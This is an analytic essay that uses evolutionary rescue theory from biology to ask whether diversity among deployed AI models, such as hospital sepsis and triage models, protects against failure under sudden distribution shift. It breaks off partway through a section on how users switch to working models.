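# Does diversity among deployed AI models protect against failure when conditions change suddenly?

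## The question: sudden change, shared models and two kinds of protection

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy or rent models from a fairly small number of suppliers, so one model can shape decisions in hundreds of places. If the world changes abruptly, and the people the model assesses stop resembling the people in its training data, a weakness in that model shows up everywhere at once. One proposed remedy is to keep the models in use varied, in the hope that some go on working when others break. Evolutionary biologists similarly ask when a varied population survives an abrupt change in its environment and when it dies out. Whether their answers help with AI depends on some definitions, above all on what it means for diversity to "protect" anybody.

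### Models in use and the changes they meet

A deployed model is one whose outputs feed into real decisions. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes, it uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A high score sets off an alert. By Epic's own count from August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals between them ran version 2 of the model, and more than 100 organisations still ran version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

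The sepsis model is small and does one job. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and that many different applications then adapt or call. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* and warned that every application built on such a model inherits its defects. In January, for example, OpenAI (2026) announced a set of healthcare products that all ran on its GPT-5.2 models at launch, and named eight American health institutions as early users. It also supplies models to firms that build their own clinical tools, including Abridge and Ambience. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool from one firm and a scheduling tool from another may therefore be relying on the same model for both without knowing it.

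A distribution shift is a change between the inputs on which developers trained and tested a model and the inputs it receives in use. The arrival of COVID-19 caused a sudden one. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Within three weeks, the share of patients setting off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The model's behaviour changed quickly across many hospitals, but the study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the predictions got worse.

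Other shifts are gradual, and *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "drift" for these. For example, *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained on unvaccinated patients to predict COVID-19 deaths would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. Vaccination campaigns take months, though, so a hospital could retrain its model along the way. This suggests calling a shift sudden if it happens faster than people can repair their models or switch to others. The same epidemic might then be sudden for a hospital that updates its software once a year and gradual for one that updates weekly.

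### Monoculture, polyculture and the lesson from farming

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use "monoculture" for a situation in which all decisions of a certain type rely on the same algorithm, and "polyculture" for one in which different decisions rely on different algorithms. For foundation models, "monoculture" should have a slightly wider meaning that also covers cases where most decisions of a certain type depend on models with the same key components, even if the products have different names.

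Sepsis prediction in American hospitals is almost, but not quite, a monoculture. All four health systems in the 2026 validation study had tuned version 2 on their own past patients, and the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, created a small polyculture in Brazil as a research exercise. They trained five different models to predict deaths among COVID-19 patients from five hospitals.

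Actual deployment is harder to classify. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a national survey that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 80% had models from their records vendor, 52% had models from third parties and 50% had built some themselves. Many hospitals evidently mix sources, but they may be taking a sepsis model from one supplier and a billing model from another, which would give them no second opinion on sepsis.

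The term "monoculture" comes from farming, and so does much of the worry about it. A single pathogen can destroy a field planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe how the comparison with crops became a mainstay of computer security before critics applied it to hiring and lending. Hedden and Raghavan explain that when a farm grows several crops, pests or disease are unlikely to destroy them all. But they warn that a quick analogy with agriculture should not convince anyone that algorithmic monoculture is bad, and they defend monoculture against several objections.

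The warning is fair, because the farming case has two features that AI may lack. First, wheat and potatoes suffer from different diseases, but models from different companies may share weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, caution that a varied set of foundation models need not have varied weaknesses. Second, a farming household pools its harvest, so if the potatoes rot, the wheat feeds the same people. A patient at a hospital whose model has failed gains nothing from a better model at another hospital, unless somebody transfers the patient or the first hospital adopts that model.

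### Five hospitals and a new disease

Suppose five hospitals in one region each use an AI model for triage, deciding which arriving patients need care first. A new infectious disease appears, and its early symptoms make it look milder than it is. The hospitals could all be using the same model, or each could be using a different one.

Suppose each model has a 30% chance of badly misjudging the new patients, and the five different models fail independently. The 30% is invented for illustration, and assuming independence is generous to the case for diversity.

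| | Same model in all five hospitals | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five hospitals fail | 30% | 0.2% |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails | 30% | 83% |
| Expected number of failing hospitals | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Polyculture almost removes the chance of total failure (0.3⁵ is about 0.002). It doesn't change the average, and it makes at least one failure much more likely. So whether diversity protects the region depends on which of these three measures we use.

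- **Some model still works at once.** Here independent models help enormously. On the day the disease arrives, at least one hospital is very probably triaging well.
- **Average performance falls less.** Independent models alone do not achieve this, as the bottom row of the table makes clear. Somebody has to exploit the differences, for instance by replacing a failing model with a working one or by combining the outputs of several.
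- **The population recovers faster.** This concerns the weeks and months after the shift, and it need not involve diversity at all.

In the Brazilian data, all five models classified the same 66.5% of test patients correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. The choice of model could have mattered only for the other 22%, for whom at least one model was right and at least one was wrong. These models had trained on COVID-19 patients, and the split might be quite different for a new disease.

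Recovery doesn't always depend on variety, because developers can sometimes repair a single model that has got worse. Subasri and colleagues used records from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a single model that predicts death in hospital. When their monitoring system detected a shift, they retrained the model on recent data, and during the pandemic the updated model outperformed a version that they had left unchanged. The repair took time. The best results came from training on the previous 60 days of data, a window that allowed for delays in recording what had happened to patients.

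Ecologists make a related distinction between two parts of resilience, the capacity to resist a disturbance and the capacity to recover from it. They do not always find that more diverse populations are more resilient. *Highly Disturbed Populations of Seagrass Show Increased Resilience but Lower Genotypic Diversity* reports greater resilience in populations that were less diverse.

### Buffering and rescue

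These two effects are called buffering and evolutionary rescue. Buffering protects a population at the moment of the shift, because some of its members still work. Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population adapts by natural selection and so survives an environmental change that would otherwise have driven it extinct.

*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) describes how a population can survive a sudden change. After the change, the average individual no longer replaces itself, so the population shrinks each generation. A few individuals may carry a gene variant that lets them more than replace themselves. If chance does not eliminate them early on, their descendants multiply while the rest die off, and the total population falls and then recovers in a U-shaped curve. Orr and Unckless call this a race against extinction. The chance of rescue depends partly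 on the population's size and how fast it declines.

They restrict their model to helpful variants that start out rare, noting that a population in which the variant was common would be in little danger of extinction. That excluded case is strong buffering, so a population that needs rescue has, almost by definition, very little buffering.

*Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* describes how a population may be saved by "having, or creating" a rare genotype that suits the new conditions. Biologists call the differences already present when conditions change "standing variation". Mutation produces new variation afterwards. The rough equivalents for AI are the differences among models already in use and the patches or retrained models that developers produce once trouble has begun.

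Among the five hospitals, buffering can easily occur without anything like rescue. Suppose that in the polyculture version the models at hospitals A and B judge the new patients correctly and the models at C, D and E do not. The region is buffered from the first day. But if C, D and E keep their models for another year, because they are tied to long contracts or have not noticed the problem, their patients are as badly off as they would have been under a failing monoculture. Anything like rescue requires the working models to spread to those three hospitals, or somebody to fix the models that failed.

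Recovery can also happen without buffering. If all five hospitals use the same model, they might all fail on the first day and receive a corrected model from their common supplier a week later. Sharing a model may even speed up recovery, because the supplier has only one model to repair.

### The argument in four premises

The case for diversity as a safeguard is seldom spelled out in full. A reasonable reconstruction runs as follows.

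Premise 1: The deployed models differ from one another.

Premise 2: These differences affect which models fail when the shift comes.

Premise 3: Users or institutions can move to the models that still work.

Premise 4: They do so before the harm is done.

Conclusion: Diversity among deployed models protects people against failure when conditions change suddenly.

Buffering requires only that the models differ and that the differences affect who fails. A smaller average loss, or a recovery in which working models replace broken ones, generally requires all four premises. Combining several models' outputs in advance is a partial exception, because nobody then has to switch in a hurry. Showing that models make different mistakes therefore falls well short of establishing the conclusion.

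None of the premises is safe to assume. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that only well-resourced developers can afford to create the most advanced models, and predicts that many AI agents will run on a small number of similar ones. Even models that differ may fail in the same way. In experiments with language models acting in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more strongly correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. If that pattern holds more widely, buying from several suppliers is a poor way to get models that fail differently.

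An organization can switch models only if it has another one available. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had a spare because version 1 kept calculating scores in the background after version 2 took over the alerts. Version 1 came from the same company and was weaker at every site. The probability that it scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it ranged from 65% to 84%, compared with 82% to 92% for version 2 and 50% for random guessing. Keeping a different model in reserve is therefore feasible, but it may be one that nobody would choose under normal conditions.

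Hospitals also need to notice a failure in time, and missed cases are harder to notice than excess alerts. When the first version of the sepsis model began to flood wards with alerts in spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, hundreds of hospitals had adopted the same model before any independent evaluation, and when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge a model's overall record. The imagined new disease, with its deceptively mild early symptoms, would lead to missed cases. Hospitals C, D and E would get no flood of alerts, and might learn that their models had failed only when patients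 they had sent to the back of the queue began to die.

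## How evolutionary rescue works

A hospital recovers from a failing model when somebody fixes or replaces it, but a population of bacteria or beetles has to rely on natural selection. Biologists can calculate the population's odds of survival from its size, how fast it is shrinking and how many useful variants it contains or is likely to produce.

### The race between decline and adaptation

Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995) coined the term "evolutionary rescue" and worked out its basic logic for an abrupt change. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014) write in *Evolutionary rescue* that a model of rescue must include a severe environmental change, account for the risk of extinction, and track the population's genetic makeup and size together, since each affects the other.

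It is important to consider genes and population size together because a type can outcompete the others and still die out. Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, distinguishes relative fitness, which is how fast a type multiplies compared with the rest of the population, from absolute fitness, which determines whether its numbers grow. Natural selection favours the type with the highest relative fitness even while the whole population is dying out, but this saves the population only if that type can at least replace itself.

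In an example from *Modeling evolutionary rescue* (Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, 2026), a population of 10,000 faces a change that makes the number of ordinary individuals decline by 8% per unit of time. One in a hundred individuals carries a helpful mutation. If the mutation adds 7 percentage points to the growth rate, the number of carriers still declines by 1%, and the population just takes longer to die out. If it adds 9 points, the number of carriers grows by 1%, and the population has a chance of lasting indefinitely.

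One of Gomulkiewicz and Holt's models concerns a trait that varies continuously, as body size does. The abrupt change moves the ideal value of the trait away from the population's average, leaving a gap d₀. In each generation selection closes a fixed share φ of the remaining gap. The average number of surviving offspring per individual in generation t is then

W(t) = W* · exp(−d₀²(1 − φ)^(2t) / 2V)

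W* is the average fitness the population would have if its trait were centred on the ideal value. V is the sum of the heritable variance in the trait, the non-heritable variance, and a term that is larger when missing the ideal reduces fitness less. The share φ is the heritable variance divided by V, so a population with more heritable variation closes the gap to the ideal faster. The population shrinks whenever W(t) is below 1.

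In an invented example, if W* is 1.2 and d₀²/2V is 0.5, each individual leaves an average of only 0.73 offspring just after the change. If selection closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation, the population shrinks for five generations, to 45% of its original size, and then grows. If selection closes only 5%, the population shrinks for ten generations, to 23%, before it grows. In both cases, a graph of population size over time is U-shaped.

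In these equations a population never quite reaches zero, so Gomulkiewicz and Holt chose a critical size below which chance events could easily drive it extinct, and calculated how long the population would stay below that size. If the population above began with 1,000 members and the critical size is 300, it never gets that low with the faster adaptation, but it spends 11 generations below 300 with the slower adaptation. Starting with more individuals or facing a smaller change also shortens this period. Related models cover gradual change by letting the ideal value keep moving. Uecker and colleagues describe the early models of abrupt change as pessimistic because they implied that only large populations facing fairly mild changes would survive.

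### The probability of rescue

The critical size is a rough stand-in for extinction. To calculate the probability of extinction, biologists usually use a simpler genetic model with two types of individual. After the change, the wild type, or ordinary form, can no longer replace itself, but the rescue mutant can.

The calculation starts with the decline. If there are N₀ wild-type individuals at the moment of the change and their numbers shrink at a constant rate r, the number left after time t is

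N(t) = N₀ · e^(−rt)

While they last, these individuals go on reproducing, and once in a while one of their offspring is a rescue mutant. Let μ be the rate at which each individual produces such mutants. (This is far lower than the overall mutation rate, because most mutations are no help.) In a short interval dt, the population produces μN(t)dt of them on average. Adding up all the intervals until the wild type has gone gives

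λDN = ∫ μN₀e^(−rt) dt = μN₀/r

DN stands for "de novo", meaning the mutants are new. The rate r is in the denominator because a population that shrinks slowly has more time to produce a useful mutant.

Some rescue mutants may have been present before the change. Their expected number is λSGV, where SGV stands for "standing genetic variation". If they made up a fraction p₀ of the population at that time, λSGV is p₀N₀.

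Most rescue mutants die out, even though the new conditions suit them. A single bacterium may die by accident before it divides, and so may its first few descendants. The establishment probability, p_est, is the chance that one mutant's descendants survive this early stage. Orr and Unckless approximate it as 2(s − r), where s is the mutant's advantage over the wild type, r is the rate at which the wild type declines, and s − r is therefore the mutant's growth rate. By this rule, a single mutant of a type that grows by 10% per generation has only about a 20% chance of establishing itself.

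Multiplying the expected number of mutants by p_est gives the expected number of successful lineages. If mutants are rare and each lineage's fate is independent of the others', the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of getting none at all is e raised to minus the expected number. The population survives unless there are none, so

P = 1 − exp(−(λSGV + λDN) · p_est)

Uecker and colleagues trace the formula to Nissen-Meyer's little-cited 1966 article on antibiotic resistance, which appeared almost three decades before anyone used the term "evolutionary rescue."

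The supply of mutations varies enormously between organisms. Alexander and colleagues put the mutation rate of plants and animals at roughly one per 100 million letters of DNA per generation. For HIV it is about 3 per 100,000 letters per replication, and the virus is so numerous and replicates so fast that any given single-letter change probably arises many times a day in an untreated patient. One such change is often enough to resist a single drug, which makes rescue of the virus close to certain. Combinations of drugs have worked better because they are harder for the virus to escape.

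### What the formula assumes

The basic formula requires that the wild type start out numerous, so that its decline is smooth and predictable. It also requires that a single mutation be enough to rescue the population, that the environment stay the same after the initial change, and that no individuals arrive from elsewhere.

The most important assumption here is that mutants succeed or fail independently. Suppose two mutants appear, each distinct mutation has a 50% chance of being useful, and useful mutations always become established. The population has a 75% chance of rescue if the mutants carry different mutations, but only a 50% chance if they carry the same one, because then either both are useful or neither is.

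*Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* works out the general case for new mutations. Real organisms may have only a few mutations that could help, and the same ones keep recurring, but the usual approach treats each mutation as a new draw from an unlimited range. Averaged over many possible sets of mutations, the chance of rescue is always lower when the set is finite. It rises with the number of different mutations available and approaches the usual result as that number becomes very large. Counting mutants can therefore overstate how many separate chances of rescue a population has.

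Migration often improves the odds of rescue. Uecker and colleagues describe models of coral reefs in which larvae from warm reefs drift to cooler reefs that are heating up, bringing heat tolerance with them. The models suggest protecting warm reefs as well as cold ones, and keeping the routes between them open so that heat-tolerant larvae can get through. Conservationists who ignored evolution would protect only the cold reefs, as refuges.

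### An example with 10,000 individuals

Suppose a population of 10,000 contains, on average, one rescue mutant when conditions change. The wild type declines at a rate of 0.1 per generation, each individual produces rescue mutants at a rate of 0.00001 per generation, and each mutant has a 20% chance of establishing itself. The expected number of new mutants during the decline is 0.00001 × 10,000 / 0.1 = 1. With two mutants expected in total, the formula gives a rescue probability of P = 1 − exp(−2 × 0.2), or about 0.33.

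| | Expected mutants already present | Expected new mutants | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| No standing variation | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Population twice as large, same frequencies | 2 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Decline twice as fast, p_est unchanged | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

Doubling the population doubles the expected number of mutants of both kinds. It does not double the chance of rescue, because some of the extra mutants appear in populations that would have survived anyway. Biologists generally expect larger populations to do better, though there are exceptions.

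The last row probably understates the harm from a faster decline, because it holds p_est fixed and a harsher environment may well slow the mutants' growth too. Under Orr and Unckless's approximation, a p_est of 0.2 and an r of 0.1 imply a mutant advantage s of 0.2. If r rises to 0.15 and s stays the same, p_est drops to 0.1 and the chance of rescue to about 0.15. If r doubles to 0.2, the mutants can only just replace themselves and the chance of rescue is zero.

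In the starting case, the two sources of mutants contribute equally. Orr and Unckless show that standing variation is the likelier source of rescue when p₀ is greater than μ/r, and new mutation when it is smaller. Population size does not affect this comparison because it changes both sources alike, but the rate of decline does. When that rate doubles in the example, the mutants already present outnumber the expected new ones by two to one. The faster a population is collapsing, the more its survival depends on variation it already has.

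That variation may have been harmful before the change. If a mutation reduced its carriers' fitness by s_d, selection would keep removing it while mutation kept reintroducing it, and its frequency would settle at about μ/s_d. Standing variation is then a more likely source of rescue than new mutations if s_d is smaller than r, the rate at which the population now declines. But Uecker and colleagues cite experiments in which some rescue mutants had no measurable disadvantage before the change.

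A population can collapse severely even when it is eventually rescued. Orr and Unckless found that adding the wild type's falling curve to the mutants' rising one gives the wrong population size when the mutants start out rare. Lineages that survive are disproportionately those that had a lucky first few generations, so they grow as though they had started with more members. For a population in the starting case that standing variation rescues, Orr and Unckless's equations put the low point at about 450 individuals, after 38 generations. Ignoring the lucky start would put it at 200, after 46. Either way, the population shrinks by more than 95% before it begins to recover. Bell adds that the population tends to fall further and recover later when rescue depends on new mutations, because the first successful one takes time to arrive.

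### Tests on yeast, bacteria and beetles

Bell and Gonzalez (2009) exposed hundreds of yeast populations of different sizes to concentrations of salt that would normally kill them. According to Uecker and colleagues, this was probably the first experiment designed to reproduce Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model. As the model predicted, the rescued populations shrank and then recovered, following a U-shaped curve. From the shape of the curve, Bell and Gonzalez inferred p₀, the frequency of rescue mutants when the salt was added, and it agreed with their separate estimate from growing yeast on plates.

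They then used p₀ to predict how large a population had to be for rescue to be likely. If every rescue mutant establishes itself, rescue should become unlikely once p₀N₀ falls below about 1, the point at which a population contains one rescue mutant on average. This prediction was correct. The formula shows why there is something like a threshold. With p_est equal to 1 and no new mutations, the chance of rescue is 63% when p₀N₀ is 1, but 10% in a population a tenth as large and over 99.9% in one ten times as large. Martin and colleagues (2013) later reanalysed the yeast data and found that the chance of rescue varied with population size as the formula predicts.

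A larger population usually contains more variation, so an experiment that changes only population size cannot show whether size or variation is responsible for rescue. Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) separated the two in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*. They grew eight bacterial populations for about 100 generations, pooled them, and started 30 "diversified" populations from the mixture. They started another 30 populations, each from a single cell type taken from the same mixture. Each of the 60 populations then received one of three doses of the antibiotic streptomycin.

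After 53 hours, between 60% and 80% of the diversified populations had recovered, depending on the dose, compared with 40% of the others. Nearly all the survivors were resistant to streptomycin, and nearly all the populations that died out were still sensitive when the researchers last found them alive. This is good evidence that variation helped populations recover through heritable resistance.

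It is a little surprising that the benefit was not larger. Before exposure, the diversified populations contained, on average, more than ten times as many resistant cells. If all the rescues had come from those cells, and each cell had the same chance of establishing itself, a tenfold increase should have raised survival from 40% to over 99%. The formula is consistent with the smaller improvement if many of the rescues came from mutations that arose after exposure, or if some populations had far more resistant cells than others. Ramsayer and colleagues could not determine which explanation was correct. They also detected no effect of dose, although theory generally predicts that harsher conditions make rescue less likely. With only ten populations for each combination of dose and type, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

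A second experiment by the same team varied population size. Of the 47 small populations, 3 survived the antibiotic, compared with 25 of 48 populations grown in 7.5 times the volume. This is close to what the formula predicts. The large populations' survival rate implies an expected number of successful lineages per population, and dividing that number by 7.5 gives a prediction of about 4 survivors among the small populations.

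Microbes are convenient for such work, but they are numerous and many reproduce asexually. In *The power of evolutionary rescue is constrained by genetic load*, Stewart, Morris and colleagues (2017) tested rescue in red flour beetles by moving starting populations of 10 or 40 beetles from wheat flour to corn flour. They used two corn diets and expected most populations on the harsher one, which contained very little yeast, to die out unless they adapted.

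In half of the treatments, which served as controls, the researchers counted the beetles in every generation and then replaced each one with a beetle from a large stock population that lived on wheat. The replacements spent one generation on corn first, so that differences in their parents' diet would not distort the comparison. These control populations could grow or shrink freely but could not adapt to corn over the generations.

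On the harsh diet, 93% of control populations founded by 10 beetles died out within eight generations, compared with 67% of those that could evolve. For populations founded by 40 beetles, the figures were 59% and 37%. On the milder diet, only one population died out, a small control population. Evolution made little difference to survival unless conditions were bad enough to threaten extinction.

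The evolving populations began to lose this benefit from about the fifth generation, apparently because isolation and inbreeding had made harmful gene variants more common. When the researchers mixed beetles from different populations, growth recovered, even on the harsh diet. The control populations avoided most of this inbreeding because their members came from the large stock, so the comparison probably understates the value of adaptation alone. Bell similarly warns that a population that has just been rescued is likely to have lost both numbers and variation, and may be less able to survive the next shock.

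### Survival with and without evolution

A population's survival counts as evolutionary rescue only if it would have died out without evolution. In the simplest models, extinction is certain without evolution, so every surviving population counts as rescued. The beetle experiment used control populations to test what would happen without evolution. Some of these also survived, so nobody can tell whether a particular evolving population would have survived without evolution.

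Uecker and colleagues discuss two ways of measuring rescue in such cases. Let P(A) be the chance of survival with evolution and P(B) the chance without it. The first measure is the excess probability of survival:

P_excess = P(A) − P(B)

The second is the chance that evolution saves a population that would otherwise have died out. If evolution never destroys a population that would have survived without it, this is

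P_cond = (P(A) − P(B)) / (1 − P(B))

They illustrate the difference with an experiment on 100 populations, in which 90 survive with evolution and 60 survive without it. In a variation, 40 survive with evolution and 10 without it.

| | 90 survive with evolution, 60 without | 40 survive with evolution, 10 without |
|---|---|---|
| Excess survival | 30% | 30% |
| Share of otherwise doomed populations that evolution saves | 75% | 33% |
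| Share of survivors that owe their survival to evolution | 33% | 75% |

Evolution saves 30 populations in both cases, which is three quarters of the 40 that needed saving in the first case but only a third of the 90 in the second.

The choice of measure can reverse which populations appear to benefit more from evolution. In the beetle experiment, evolution raised survival by 26 percentage points in populations founded by 10 beetles and by 22 points in those founded by 40, so the smaller populations seem to have gained more. But evolution saved about 28% of the small populations that would otherwise have died out, compared with about 37% of the larger ones. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion, and Stewart and colleagues found no significant difference in how much evolution helped at the two founding sizes. The second calculation also assumes that evolution caused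 no extinctions, which is doubtful when inbreeding was harming the beetles.

Both measures depend on how one defines "without evolution". For a rare rescue mutant, one can compare the population with an identical one that lacks the mutant and cannot produce it. Choosing a comparison is harder when all individuals vary a little. A modeller could give every individual the average trait value, but that removes the variation itself as well as the population's ability to evolve. Another option is to keep the variation but stop offspring from inheriting it, which is closer to what the beetle researchers did. A probability of rescue also always refers to some period, because almost any population survives for a day and none survives every future change.

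A proper comparison is rarely possible outside the laboratory. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* points out that estimating a probability of extinction requires following many replicate populations for many generations. Researchers also cannot control the weather or the food supply, so a population may recover simply because conditions have improved.

It is hard to tell whether evolution has saved Tasmanian devils from extinction. A contagious facial cancer has reduced their populations by more than 80%, but some long-infected populations seem to have stabilised at low numbers. There is strong evidence that the devils have evolved rapidly in response to the disease. Early models predicted a high risk of extinction, which would suggest a rescue. More recent models that leave out evolution predict better odds of survival. Uecker and colleagues note that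 this could be because the models and data have improved, or because the newer data already reflect the devils' evolution.

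## Carrying the rescue model over to deployed AI models

The rescue formula describes organisms that reproduce, mutate and die without anyone choosing it, whereas AI models spread, change and disappear because people adopt, retrain and withdraw them. Nobody appears to have published a rescue model for deployed AI systems, so applying the formula to them is an extrapolation from biology.

The closest work is theoretical. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare how fast a population adapts to an abrupt change through natural selection alone, selection plus inherited learning, and a deliberate search for improvements. They calculate how long adaptation takes, but not the chance that the population dies out first. In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) proves that deliberately pushing a swarm of models away from their optimal settings can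 improve performance in a changing environment. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of AI risk from ecological models.

*The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* also describes a form of rescue that doesn't depend on genes. In "cultural rescue", a declining population recovers because a practice that helps people survive spreads by copying. Recovery comes sooner if people prefer to copy the helpful practice. Hospitals that copy one another's choice of software would be doing something similar.

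| Term in the rescue model | Nearest counterpart in AI | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A deployment: one model with its instructions and tools, in use at one site | Partly, because identical deployments fail together |
| Reproduction | Adoption, fine-tuning or distillation | Partly, because traits pass on but people decide what to copy |
| Mutation | A patch or a retrained model | Poorly, because engineers aim at the fault |
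| Death | Withdrawal | Poorly, because a failing model can stay in use |
| Fitness | Growth in use | Only where use depends on performance |
| Extinction | No working model for a task | Partly, because people can reverse it |

### Individuals and copies

The formula depends heavily on the number of individuals, so it matters what counts as an individual. Suppose each individual has a 1% chance of coping with a shift. Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model ran in 731 hospitals. If each hospital counts as an individual that copes or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one copes is 99.9%. If all the hospitals run the same model with the same settings, they count as one individual, and the chance is 1%.

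Counting distinct models can also understate diversity, because one model can behave very differently under different instructions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 AI agents that all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given before each task. After 25 rounds of selection, agents in one kind of market answered 94% of arithmetic questions correctly, compared with 10% in another.

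In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) argue that AI agents should be compared by their complete configuration, including instructions, memory and tools, although their experiments used models without those additions. It is therefore reasonable to treat each deployment as an individual and its configuration as its genotype. This defines what to count in the formula, but it does not make the deployments' failures independent.

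### Reproduction and inheritance

A model can reproduce in several ways. When another hospital subscribes to it, the result is an exact copy. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on narrower data, produces a modified descendant. In distillation, developers train a new model on an old one's outputs, which can pass on the old one's flaws.

The largest study of inheritance among models is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). The researchers collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and linked fine-tuned models to their parents. One family consists of an IBM language model and 146 descendants over five generations. The researchers treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and intended task, as its DNA.

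Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, as inheritance would predict, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation should produce the opposite pattern, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a parent from its child. Developers must often be changing the same things in the same direction. The licence changed in 15% of the roughly 320,000 parent-child pairs where Laufer and colleagues could compare it, and the task changed in 23% of cases. Of the licence changes, 84% followed a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive to permissive.

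This is good evidence of fast, directed change in how developers describe their models, but weak evidence about failures, because a fine-tuned model can have a new licence and still have all its parent's weaknesses. Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from software that fills in documentation automatically, since about 30% of derivative models have documentation labelled as automatically generated.

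A large family of models is not necessarily heavily used, and a published descendant that nobody uses adds nothing to the population of deployed models. *Differential Replication in Machine Learning* (2020) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which over 60% of the models that companies developed never went into production.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tested inheritance in AI models by starting three lineages from one small language model. In each of six generations, a child model began with its parent's adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights), learned a new skill and passed on the updated adapter. In lineages that never merged with others, performance on the first skill did not decline, and average accuracy over all six skills ended at about 80%. The training data included examples of old skills in every generation, which probably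 helped.

Children therefore inherited what their parents had learned. Biologists rejected this kind of inheritance, which they associate with Lamarck, but Gilestro observes that a file of weights makes it trivial. Engineers can pass a repair from one version to all later versions in the same way.

### Fitness, withdrawal and extinction

A deployed model's equivalent of absolute fitness is the growth or decline in its use, which depends on performance only to the extent that users favor models that perform better.

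Pilgrim and colleagues simulated two markets in which each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each error, while the other ignored errors and charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were rewritten versions of a successful agent's prompt.

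Accuracy began at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the market where errors cost money and fell to 10% in the one where writing more cost money, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. In a control condition without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but some of the improvement in the market where errors cost money may have come from rewriting rather than selection.

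Selection also reduced variety. By the last round, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived in the control condition, compared with 5.1 in the market that fined errors and 1.3 in the market that charged for length. Competition before a shift could therefore remove the standing variation that a population needs to survive it. A market of 20 agents doing arithmetic differs greatly from hospital procurement, but the mechanism requires only that successful configurations replace unsuccessful ones.

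Withdrawing an AI model is a poor match for the death of a bacterium that cannot cope with an antibiotic, because a model that cannot cope with a new disease keeps running until somebody turns it off. The number of deployments might not fall at all. Counting only working deployments makes more sense, but their number drops as soon as the shift arrives, whereas the formula assumes that the wild type shrinks at a steady rate r. For AI, the time available for a repair depends on how long users will tolerate a failing model and how much harm it does meanwhile. People may also withdraw models for reasons unrelated to performance, such as the launch of a cheaper version.

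Extinction is easier to translate, since it means that no deployed model still does a particular job adequately. Unlike the extinction of a species, this need not be permanent, because developers can reinstall a stored model. Gilestro compares earlier versions to a seed bank, from which a plant population can recover lost variants. But a stored model helps only if it suits the new conditions, and one that predates the shift may fail for the same reasons as its successor. People can also take over some jobs. If a hospital has no working triage model, its nurses can do the triage, unless the hospital has come to depend so heavily on the software that it no longer employs enough of them.

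### Selection by switching

If some deployed models still work after a shift, users can move to them, and the working models then spread much as a favourable gene variant does. Uecker and colleagues give the standard equation for a population with two types:

dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of deployments that use a working model, and s measures how strongly users favour it over the failing one. The factor p(1 − p) makes switching slow at first, when few users have a working model for others to copy, and again near the end, when few users are left to switch.

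Solving the equation gives the time until half of all deployments use a working model:

t = (1/s) · ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

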